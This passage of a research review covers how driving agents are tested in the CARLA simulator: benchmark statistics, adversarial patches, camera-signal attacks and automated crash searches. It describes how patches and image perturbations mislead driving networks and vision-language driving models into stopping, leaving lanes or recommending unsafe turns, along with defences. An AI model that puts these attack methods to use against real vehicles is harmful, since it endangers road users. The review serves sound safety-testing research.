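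How many repetitions a ranking needs depends on the spread and on the gap between the agents. If both agents have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and each drives the whole benchmark n times, chance alone will rarely (about one time in twenty) produce a difference between their averages larger than

d = 1.96 · σ · √(2/n)

*MeanFuser* (2026) lists a driving score of 37.31, with a standard deviation of 5.35, for the agent Latent TransFuser on Longest6, an earlier set of 36 routes averaging 1,500 metres. It also reports that its own agent beat DiffusionDrive by 5.81 points and the older TransFuser by 22.78. Suppose the standard deviation describes repeated runs and holds for all these agents. With three runs each, the threshold d is about 8.6 points, so the lead over DiffusionDrive could be luck. Seven runs each would bring the threshold below 5.81, and about 14 would give a four-in-five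 chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The lead over TransFuser would exceed the threshold even with one run each.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they treat the standard deviation as known, and an estimate from three runs is unreliable. More repetitions also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of routes. With 220 routes and a success rate near 70 per cent, a different but equally fair selection of routes would typically shift the result by about three percentage points. A benchmark needs more routes to reduce that uncertainty. When two agents drive the same routes, comparing them route by route also helps, because hard routes then count against both.

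## Experiments with adversarial patches and sensor attacks

In an adversarial experiment, researchers change an agent's input or surroundings in a way meant to make it err (an adversarial perturbation), and compare the same drive with and without the change. Benchmark routes test how an agent drives without such deception. The best-known perturbation is the adversarial patch, a printed or rendered image that covers part of a scene, such as a poster or a square of road. A program chooses the patch's pixels to mislead a vision model. Other attacks interfere with the camera signal itself.

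A model-level failure is a wrong output from one neural network, such as a false stop-sign detection, while a system-level failure is wrong behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as an unneeded stop or a collision. Many model-level failures never affect how the car drives, and researchers can use CARLA to find out why.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and means

A threat model is a description of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Attack results mean little without one, because a researcher who is allowed to read the network's parameters and alter every camera image can usually cause a crash.

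Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tried to cause a particular manoeuvre, either stopping or leaving the lane. Sahu and colleagues counted any disruption of safe driving as a success. A particular manoeuvre is harder to cause, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

An attacker with white-box access has the network's parameters and can calculate how a change to each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and must learn from the network's outputs on test images. An attacker who cannot obtain those outputs can develop the patch on a similar network, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. White-box access may cover only part of the driving agent. In Wong and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the vision network's parameters, perhaps from a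 public repository, but knows nothing about the controller, the rules or the other sensors.

Attack methods range from posters and clothing to interfering with the camera hardware and editing the images directly, which requires access to the car's computer. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker can place a patch once, in a public spot, but cannot change it later or affect lidar or satellite positioning. They also assume that no human is supervising the car, so the patch does not have to look innocent.

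### Optimising a patch over many views

A moving car sees a patch from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works from one position may fail from the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which optimises the patch for its average effect over many views. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, write it as

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ P(y | A(x, t, p)) ], with x drawn from X and t from T

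Here x is a camera image from a collection X, and t is a random transformation from a set T, such as a change of size, angle or position. A(x, t, p) is the image with the transformed patch p pasted into it, and y is the output the attacker wants, such as "stop sign". P is the probability that the network gives this output, and E is the average over images and transformations. In practice, the program averages over a small random sample, adjusts the patch's pixels to raise that average, and repeats with a new sample.

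The average covers only the conditions in X and T. A patch optimised for changes of angle and distance may still fail in rain or when a low sun changes its colours. Researchers often restrict the patch further by adding terms that favour smooth patterns and printable colours.

Wong and colleagues used CARLA both to make the patch and to test it. They first drove each agent through the chosen place several times and recorded its camera images. They then calculated the patch's position and size in each image, inserted it there, and optimised it on the resulting composites. To test the finished patch, they loaded it into the running simulator as a surface texture and started an ordinary Leaderboard scenario, with the agent's code unchanged.

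### From painted lines to complete agents

In the first such experiments in CARLA, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) found that black lines painted on the road could mislead end-to-end driving agents (*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*). The attacks were highly effective in right turns and less so when the car was driving straight.

In a follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for the best lines. This method uses earlier results to choose the next pattern, which saves simulation time because each trial requires a simulated drive. They also introduced "hijacking", in which the lines make the car follow a path the attacker has chosen.

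According to Wong and colleagues, this line of work used a network developed for CARLA 0.8 that predicted driving actions directly. Later agents have more steps between camera input and vehicle control. Many predict waypoints, a short series of points for the car to pass through, and a PID controller converts these into steering and throttle. Some also have rules that can override the network.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) reports that the effects of image attacks varied widely on an agent that drives by waypoints. The Basic Iterative Method, a standard attack algorithm, sent the car off the road to the right at the start of every run. Under another attack, HopSkipJump, the car mostly followed its route, but its waypoints kept changing direction, and it left the road in some curves and ran more red lights. Under a third, which shifts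 and rotates the image, the car drove about as well as in the undisturbed runs.

Wong and colleagues argue that many earlier studies attacked a single network without measuring what a vehicle would do. They add that other studies tested complete vehicles, but on custom systems and courses that other groups could not easily reproduce. The open-source agents on the CARLA Leaderboard made it possible to avoid both problems.

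### Three Leaderboard agents at two places

Wong and colleagues chose TCP, NEAT and Rails, three agents that use only cameras to perceive their surroundings. NEAT's network predicts waypoints, Rails' predicts driving commands, and TCP's predicts both. They tested the agents in Town 2 on one straight road and one right-hand bend, where all three drove without an infraction when there was no patch.

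For the stopping attack, the team placed a patch on the straight road. With a network that predicts waypoints, the optimisation looked for a pattern that made the sum of their squared distances from the car as small as possible:

A = Σᵢ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

The car is at the origin, so a path with a small A stays close to it, and the controller stops the car. All three agents stopped and failed to complete the route. For TCP, the researchers also ran the drive without a patch, with a patch of random noise, and with a patch optimised without correcting for how colours look in the simulator. The car stopped only for the corrected patch, and did so in all three trials. Since it did not stop for the noise patch, TCP does not stop for just any strange square on the road.

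Steering attacks were harder. On the straight road, the patches had to send the car left into the opposite lane, and on the bend they had to make it drive straight on. In tests on TCP and NEAT, the patches changed the networks' predictions as intended, but the cars stayed in their lanes. On the straight road, for instance, TCP's waypoints pointed left but its steering command did not.

Both agents have a rule for such cases. If the predicted path points too far away from the next target point on the route, the agent ignores the path and steers towards the target point. To check that this rule was responsible, the researchers replaced the predicted angle with a constant left turn, and the cars still stayed in their lanes. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch caused a lane infraction.

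The researchers could trace the cause inside a complete agent by swapping one signal or disabling one component, which an outsider could hardly do in a commercial car.

The result for NEAT is less clear. With the rules off, the patch still failed on the bend, and Wong and colleagues suspect that the PID controller counteracted it. Yet the same controller carried out the constant left-turn command, and the car left its lane. The patch may therefore have failed because it changed the predicted angle too little or too briefly, rather than because the controller blocks false commands.

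The direction rule may also explain why stopping was easier. It compares the path's direction with that of the target point. A very short path can still point the right way, in which case the rule would not correct it.

Wong and colleagues calculate from the routes in the Leaderboard's scenarios that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at 30 per cent or more of the locations in Town 2. This figure is for one agent in one small town. Attacks could still fail at the remaining locations, because the patch would have to mislead the network for long enough.

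The rule resembles the override in Bench2Drive's controller, which gave UniAD a higher score than its own driving would have earned. A car that steers towards the next target point whenever its cameras disagree could hit an obstacle that the cameras had correctly identified. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving. An attacker who knew the rule might also keep the false path just within its limits. Wong and colleagues recommend that future threat models include knowledge of an agent's code.

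### How realistic the patch test was

CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the patches, and the team did not find a satisfactory way to predict the effect, so it switched off lighting for the patch, which then kept its colours in sun and shadow. This favoured the attacker, because sun and shadow would affect the colours of a printed patch. The uncorrected patch failed, which shows how much small differences in colour can matter. The success of the stopping attack is therefore weak evidence that a printed version would work outdoors.

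The attacker also had the exact parameters of each network and camera images from the test location. The stopping attack used a patch of 4 square metres, and the steering attack used two patches of 6 square metres. Passers-by or road crews might well remove patches that large.

TCP, NEAT and Rails are research systems from 2021 and 2022, and Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses them. Unlike many newer agents, none of the three combines camera images with lidar. A flat picture on the road does not change lidar distances, so an agent with both sensors has evidence that the lane is clear. But it might not use that evidence. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drove into a wall with a photograph of a road on it, even though it has lidar.

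Two sites are too few to estimate how often an attack would work. *Off the Rails* (2026) shows how much the choice of scene can matter. It tested patches on recorded scenes from NAVSIM, where, unlike in CARLA, the agent does not replan. In one selected recording, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners, while a random texture left their collision rates unchanged. Over a large set of recordings, a single general-purpose patch was much weaker. It lowered the score of the planner GTRS-Dense by at most 3.3 per cent, but still had a serious effect on DiffusionDrive, raising the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent.

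### Two pedestrians with half a patch each

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues examined the role of time. Their patch was a picture of a red camellia, altered so that a vision network would take it for a stop sign. To keep it looking like a flower, they added a penalty for every departure from the original picture:

L_total = L + k · ‖patch − flower‖₂

L is low when the network detects a stop sign, and k sets the weight given to the disguise. The team optimised the patch on YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, using images from five CARLA towns, and then tested it on a different agent in a sixth town, Town 7.

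The agent was SimLingo, which is built around a language model. Of the 27 Leaderboard agents the researchers looked through, only SimLingo stopped fully at stop signs and drove on where there were none. They suggest the others may have failed because the Leaderboard's penalty for running a stop sign is small.

On the surrogate detector, the patch succeeded in 32.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for the unaltered flower. It also made SimLingo stop when mounted on a sign pole in CARLA. On a pedestrian's T-shirt, the patch was too small to make SimLingo stop, although it worked when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian. They therefore split the patch between two pedestrians, positioned so that the halves lined up in the car's camera view.

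The team ran each condition 10 times at an intersection where it had removed the stop sign. A stop counted only if the agent was reporting a stop sign at the time. A single pedestrian never stopped the car, whether standing or walking, and neither did two standing pedestrians, whatever they wore. The table shows the results for two pedestrians walking along the pavement at about the car's speed.

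| Clothing of the two walking pedestrians | Stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Plain shirts | 1 |
| Both halves of the patch | 5 |
| Left half of the patch only | 3 |
| Right half of the patch only | 2 |
| Both halves of the unaltered flower | 3 |
| Left half of the flower only | 3 |
| Right half of the flower only | 2 |

There is strong evidence that movement matters. Across all seven kinds of clothing, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with walking pairs and in none of 70 with standing pairs. The evidence for an effect of the optimised pattern is much weaker. The car stopped five times for the patch and three times for the unaltered flower, a difference that chance would often produce (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.65), and even the comparison with plain shirts is inconclusive (p ≈ 0.14). SimLingo also reported stop signs about as often for the walking pair with the plain flower as for the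 pair with the patch (23.0 and 22.3 times per run), so a red, roundish picture may be enough to produce the effect.

The shirts did not cause all of SimLingo's stop-sign reports. With no pedestrians present, it still reported a stop sign six times per run on average, apparently because it had learned to associate that kind of intersection with stop signs.

The persistence of a false detection matters because an agent makes a new decision many times per second. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h and its agent makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. If the agent mistakes a shirt for a stop sign in one frame and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car loses only about 1 km/h before the agent corrects the mistake in the next frame. A full stop takes about 1.4 seconds, or 28 such decisions in a row. Pedestrians who keep pace with the car stay in view for longer. A car that has slowed down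 also takes longer to pass them, which leaves time for more false detections.

The simulation set the pedestrians' speed directly from the car's. Two people on a real pavement would have to judge the car's speed by eye while keeping the halves of the picture aligned for a camera whose position they might not know.

### Attacks on the camera signal

Sahu and colleagues tested three attacks that do not require a patch. The first blurs the images, imitating the effect of sound waves on the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds coloured strips across the picture, imitating electromagnetic interference. The third is a digital attack that makes small colour changes, causing object detectors to register objects that are not there. The researchers altered the simulated images in all three cases, so the tests show how such images affect an agent but not how easily someone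 could produce them on a moving car.

The two agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks did not affect the lidar. Each agent drove one busy 1,130-metre route in Town 1. The table gives driving scores when the attack affected every frame / every 4th frame / every 11th frame, at 20 frames per second.

| Attack | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
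| Blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, smaller changes | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, larger changes | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100 / 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100 |

Constant blur severely impairs both agents, even with working lidar, and its effect weakens steadily as the attack becomes less frequent. The results in the other rows are much less regular. TransFuser drove perfectly when strong interference hit every fourth frame, but scored 21.6 when it hit only every eleventh. InterFuser scored higher under several attacks than in the undisturbed drive, where it lost points because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

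Chance probably explains part of this pattern. Scores such as 60 and 36 correspond exactly to one and two vehicle collisions on a completed route (0.6 and 0.6²), as one would expect from a single drive per condition. A collision that would have happened anyway can therefore look like the effect of an attack. The large drops under constant blur are convincing, but the smaller differences need repeated runs to confirm them.

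Quite different drives can also receive very low scores. TransFuser covered about 65 per cent of the route under constant blur, with many infractions. Under constant strong interference, it got stuck after about three metres, with no infractions.

Sahu and colleagues conclude that attacking about two frames per second can be enough to cause hazardous driving. Persistence mattered more in the pedestrian experiment because the goal was to make the car stop fully at a chosen place, which takes many consistent errors. An attacker trying to cause any accident at all may need only one error at a bad moment in heavy traffic.

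InterFuser generally lost less than TransFuser, which the researchers attribute to its safety controller, which restricts the agent's commands. This agrees with what Wong and colleagues found about rules. But the controller did not help against constant blur, under which InterFuser covered only 9 per cent of the route.

### Agents built on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Some recent driving agents use one to interpret the scene and choose actions, partly because it can output explanations of its decisions. Research on attacks against these agents is growing, but only a few experiments measure how the agents drive under attack.

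In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked LMDrive, an agent that drives in CARLA by following written instructions. They had no access to LMDrive's parameters and sent it no test images. They first used GPT-4o, a commercial model, to write false but coherent descriptions of the scene, working back from a driving error to a misperception that could have caused it. The attack then changed the camera image so that CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, scored it as closer to the false description. A second objective reversed CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe.

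A new attack altered LMDrive's images every 50 frames and lowered its driving score from 49.3 to 40.0, averaged over three runs. The agent covered 54.6 per cent of the route instead of 59.3 and committed more infractions. In one drive, it left a straight road and hit a fence. Ten general-purpose or earlier attacks lowered the score by about 7 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for the new one. The new attack's lead over the strongest of these is modest, since that attack lowered the score to 42.9, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

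*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an earlier attack on LMDrive that worsened the agent's infraction measure by 23.9 per cent. In one example, the car turned off its route towards a petrol station. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack needed access to the model's parameters. When they developed the attack on a different model, it lowered LMDrive's score only to 47.0.

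Patches on advertising panels produced more striking results, but on a different measure. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes. In one, the car approached a pedestrian on a crosswalk near a bus shelter that displayed a patch. In the other, a patch on a billboard beside a motorway was meant to make the models recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without an attack. The share of descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian fell from about 90–95 per cent to between 21 and 48 per cent.

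Errors typically lasted for six to eight consecutive sampled frames, half a second apart, which is long enough to matter if the car acts on the advice. The success rate measures recommendations, though, not collisions or changes of course. In Wong and colleagues' steering tests, patches also changed the predictions, but the cars stayed in their lanes. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48 per cent of frames but gave the unsafe advice in 68 per cent, so it must sometimes have done both in the same frame.

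An attacker may not know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the same group tested each model's patch on the other two models. At the crosswalk, the patches kept 73 to 91 per cent of their original success and produced the unsafe advice in 58 to 72 per cent of cases. The researchers trace most of the weakness to the networks that process the images, some of which are closely related. Each combination had five trials. The comparison drives had no patch, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of an ordinary bright poster. The other studies did this by including a noise patch or a plain flower.

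Much of the remaining work tests driving less directly. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimised a camouflage pattern on 6,000 CARLA images and scored Dolphins' answers about perception, prediction and planning. In a competition described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), participants altered images and questions to make driving models answer wrongly. The models were persistently vulnerable to writing inside the camera images. A model that reads text in a scene may treat it as information about the road, but the competition did not test whether this would affect how a car drives.

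### Defences

The rules in TCP and NEAT are among the few defences shown to affect a car's path, although they were not designed to counter attacks. Researchers have also tested defences that clean the images, combine several models or detect attacks.

Wang and colleagues tried eight defences against their own attack. The best for LMDrive was a network that removes noise from the images before they reach the agent. It raised the driving score from 40.0 to 47.5, close to the 49.3 without an attack. Smoothing the images gave 46.6, adding safety reminders to the written instructions gave at most 44.5, and limiting extreme steering commands gave only 41.4.

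The same defences were less effective for models that only answer questions. Denoising raised DriveLM's score under attack from 46.3 to 46.7, compared with 53.6 without an attack. Two image transformations made Dolphins' answers worse than they were with no defence, probably because they also removed useful detail.

Combining the answers of several models might reduce the success of patch attacks if the models make different mistakes. Fernandez and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, but 58 to 64 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

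Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², that labels each set of images as normal or as one of their three attacks. It checks for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and for sudden changes between consecutive frames. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. An existing detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1 per cent with about twenty times as many parameters.

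The detector's perfect score covers only the three attacks it was trained on, so its performance on other attacks is unknown. A simpler method trained only on normal images could distinguish blurred images from normal ones, but not images with interference or ghost objects. The detector was not connected to a driving agent, so there is no driving score with it switched on. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could come to a safe halt after an alarm, but this would achieve the goal of an attacker who wants the car to stop.

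None of these tests includes an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises against it. Sahu and colleagues argue that this would be difficult with sound or radio waves, which would have to produce a very precise pattern despite background noise. Their argument is plausible for blur and interference but weaker for ghost objects, because a program sets those pixel values directly. An attacker using patches can include the defence in the optimisation, so the results for denoising and combined models are best read as measuring protection against an attacker who has not prepared for these defences.

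### Adding physical vehicles

The simulated experiments cannot establish how likely a deployed car is to suffer a successful attack. That likelihood depends on how often people attempt attacks, what they know about the car, how a printed patch looks in changing light, and what the car's other sensors and safety systems do. The experiments assume an attacker who is already in place, often with ideal information, and they test driving agents that are not sold commercially.

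Physical tests can fill part of the gap. Wang and colleagues tested printed patches on two small robot cars, JetBot and LIMO, by attaching the patches to a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle on an indoor track. The patches reduced the number of runs completed without a collision from 13 of 18 to 2 of 18. The effect is large, but the robots used a control system put together for the experiment, in which the driving model Dolphins chose the manoeuvres and a general language model turned them into wheel commands. The robots also failed more than a quarter of their runs without an attack.

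*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects CARLA 0.9.15 to physical vehicles. The top layer provides common commands for launching attacks, the middle layer runs the simulation, and the bottom layer passes control commands to a vehicle in a physical copy of the scene. A tester can begin with software alone, add the car's hardware, and then use the whole vehicle. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. A language model can also choose a nearby car and make it drive dangerously.

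MetAdv supports Apollo, the driver-assistance software openpilot, the same two robot cars and five commercial models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Xiaomi SU7. It can also record a human driver's eye movements and brain activity and count how often the driver takes over. Such data would help show whether a supervising person notices the error in time, which tests with a purely simulated agent leave open. The three-page paper presents the equipment and gives no attack results for any of the vehicles.

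## Automated searches for failures and estimates of their frequency

In the patch experiments, researchers chose the place and the deception in advance. Falsification instead uses a program to search for scenario parameters that make the agent break a stated safety requirement. The program can try hundreds of combinations of weather, traffic and other drivers' moves that nobody would have thought to script. It can find failures without a model of real traffic, but estimating how often they would happen on the road requires one.

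### How a search works

Take a scenario in which another car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle and then keeps its speed. It has two parameters: the gap g between the cars at the moment of the cut-in, in metres, and the speed difference v, the number of metres per second by which the ego vehicle is faster. Suppose the safety requirement is that the cars never come within 2 metres of each other. The tester turns this into a number:

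ρ = minₜ d(t) − 2

Here d(t) is the distance between the cars at time t, so ρ is the margin left at the closest point. A negative ρ means that the agent broke the requirement. Unlike a pass/fail result, ρ lets a program distinguish a comfortable pass from a narrow one and detect which changes bring the cars closer.

An optimiser then varies g and v to push ρ below zero. If the agent reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the smallest distance is g − v/2 − v²/12. The optimiser does not have this formula. It gets only the value of ρ from each simulated run, and three runs might look like this:

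| Run | Gap g (m) | Speed difference v (m/s) | Smallest distance (m) | ρ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

The third run is a failure even though the cars never touch, because the requirement was a 2-metre margin.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists the usual optimisers. Genetic algorithms recombine the parameters of the most dangerous runs so far. Surrogate models approximate ρ for untried parameters with little computation, so the program simulates only the promising ones. Reinforcement learning trains the other road users to cause failures. None of these methods requires access to the agent's internals, so they work on both end-to-end and modular agents.

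Automated searches are not guaranteed to find a failure even if one exists, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. They also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the search space unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

### ANTI-CARLA

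*ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presented an early framework for automated failure searches in CARLA. The user lists the conditions to vary and their ranges. The framework draws values, runs a scene of 30 to 60 seconds, and adds up the infractions using the CARLA Leaderboard's weights. It searches for conditions that make this total high. The framework supports sensor faults such as a covered camera, but the published runs varied only cloud, rain, time of day and the amount of traffic.

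Ramakrishna and colleagues tested LBC (Learning by Cheating), an agent that drives by camera and learned by imitating another agent with access to the simulator's ground truth. LBC had scored 100 per cent on the original CARLA benchmark. They ran 100 scenes in each of two towns with purely random conditions, and another 100 in each with a guided search. When a random draw led to a high infraction score, the guided search tried similar conditions next. Otherwise it drew at random again.

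| Town | Search | Failed scenes (of 100) | Scenes with a collision | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3 | Random | 17 | 9 | 325 |
| Town 3 | Guided | 27 | 13 | 384 |
| Town 5 | Random | 13 | 7 | 140 |
| Town 5 | Guided | 21 | 10 | 176 |

The guided search took longer but found about 30 per cent more failures per hour. The failures it found also formed clusters, mostly in heavy rain and at dusk, which made the likely causes easier to identify. LBC tended to hit the vehicle ahead in these conditions, and in one dry scene it struck a pillar near the end of a tunnel.

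A perfect benchmark score is compatible with a failure rate of 13 per cent or more because the tests measured different things. The original benchmark used two small towns and required only that the car arrive in time. Ramakrishna and colleagues used larger towns and counted any collision, infraction or incomplete route as a failure.

None of the percentages in the table estimates how often LBC would fail in ordinary driving. The guided search was designed to find failures, so its rate is too high. The random search drew every level of rain from none to the maximum with equal probability, but these levels are not equally common in any real climate.

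Failure counts can also mislead in comparisons between agents. TransFuser failed 23 times and LBC 13 times on the same 100 random scenes in Town 5. But most of TransFuser's failures were timeouts, and it had significantly fewer collisions and other infractions than LBC.

### Traffic generated to cause crashes

Later searches control the other road users as well as the weather. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the area around the ego vehicle into a grid of nine cells, with the ego vehicle in one of them. Each hostile car follows a script, which is a sequence of cells and target speeds. For example, "front left at 32 mph, then directly ahead at 32 mph" is a cut-in. A small language model, the "student", writes these scripts in batches of ten, and CARLA runs them. When the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving, a stronger model, the "teacher", reads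 the recent results and gives the student new instructions.

Ghazal and colleagues compared the method with others on a map of multi-lane roads, running each ten times in each of two set-ups that differed in how the ego vehicle chose its speed. The method produced a collision in 90.79 per cent of scenarios on average, after a mean of 18.3 seconds. The collision rate was 79.09 per cent for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid, and 64.03 per cent for ChatScene, which generates scenarios from text descriptions without feedback from the simulator. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), but its results varied much more between runs.

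A search can easily produce a high collision rate by generating crashes that no driver could avoid, but these provide no information about the agent. In the cut-in example, if the other car cuts in 5 metres ahead while the ego vehicle is travelling 10 metres per second faster, the ego vehicle cannot brake in time. Even with no reaction time and braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would close the gap by 6.25 metres before matching the other car's speed.

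Ghazal and colleagues therefore checked whether each collision was avoidable. They examined the two seconds before impact and called the collision avoidable if, at any moment, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than the stopping distance

d_stop = v² / (2 · 6.5) + 1.5

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, 6.5 is an assumed braking rate in metres per second squared, and 1.5 is a margin in metres. At 20 metres per second, the car would need 32.3 metres. When CARLA's Traffic Manager drove the ego vehicle, 60.04 per cent of collisions were avoidable by this test. The figure was 39.80 per cent in one set-up and 80.27 per cent in the other, so it depended heavily on how the ego vehicle chose its speed.

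The researchers say they chose the thresholds themselves, and they regard the result as weak evidence that a failure is correctable. The formula also leaves out reaction time. If another vehicle hit the car from behind, the formula would count the collision as avoidable because the road ahead was clear, even though braking would have made it worse.

An avoidable collision can still be implausible, for example if a driver deliberately steers into the ego vehicle from two lanes away. Other methods check for this by comparing the hostile cars with recorded or predicted human driving. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) scores each possible path of a nearby car by multiplying three terms: the path's probability under a traffic-prediction model, how likely and how early it leads to a collision, and how smooth it is. An improbable path gets a low score even if it would certainly cause a crash. *CCFM*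 (2026) measures plausibility after generation, by how often cars leave the road and how far the distribution of their motion differs from that in recordings. These averages can look normal even if the manoeuvre that caused the crash is implausible.

A recurring problem in this research is that many generated crashes are the other driver's fault. According to figures collected in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), a manual review attributed 151 of 192 accidents found by AV-Fuzzer to the other vehicles. For DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31. Even on the CARLA Leaderboard, which is not designed to cause crashes, the ego vehicle was not to blame for 25 of 104 accidents.

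Searches can also count the same failure many times. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios with 52 accidents, but according to Li and colleagues, only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle should drive.

### From finding failures to estimating their frequency

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A developer who wants to fix an agent can start by finding any failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one. Deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road requires an estimate of the probability of failure.

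The direct way to estimate a probability is to simulate ordinary traffic and count. If a failure happens once in 10,000 drives, 1,000 simulated drives will usually contain none. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Fᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and Fᵢ is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The probability of that run's traffic is p(xᵢ) on real roads and q(xᵢ) in the altered simulation. The weight wᵢ is low for events that the simulation has made more common.

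Suppose the agent fails if and only if a driver ahead makes one particular mistake, which has a probability of 0.0001 per drive. The tester makes the mistake occur in one drive out of ten, so each drive with the mistake has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. In 1,000 drives, about 100 fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the true value. The estimate would typically be off by about 9 per cent due to chance. Plain simulation would need about 1.1 million drives for the same precision.

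The accuracy of the estimate depends on p, the assumed distribution of real traffic. If drivers actually make the mistake three times as often as p assumes, the true failure probability is 0.0003, but the calculation still returns 0.0001. More runs only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. Errors can also multiply, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of its moves. If a crash requires three successive moves and p underestimates the probability of each by a factor of 1.5, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.4.

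A single study's estimate can also be far off if the agent has a fault that the tester did not think to make more common. Suppose the agent has a second fault, also with a probability of 0.0001, which the simulation leaves at its natural frequency. The true total is then 0.0002. In about nine out of ten studies of 1,000 runs, the second fault never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true value. In most of the others, it appears once with a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the true value. The method is still unbiased, in the sense that the average over many such studies is correct.

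### A crash rate for Autoware

The most complete application of these ideas to open driving software comes from the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the traffic distribution, starting with a model of normal driving based on recorded data. Since such a model produces too few crashes, they added human error. At each step, a simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types matched accident statistics.

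In the accelerated version of this traffic, the program identifies the most dangerous car at each moment. To measure danger, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make a certain move by the probability that the move would lead to a crash. It then makes that car's dangerous moves more likely and leaves all other cars to drive normally. Moves that no human would make have zero probability in the driving model, so they never occur in the accelerated traffic.

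*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Autoware would crash 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile on a simulated copy of the university's test track, or about once every 530 kilometres. The average crash rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, a thousand times lower. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that the same estimate took about 3,500 test episodes and 936 hours of computing.

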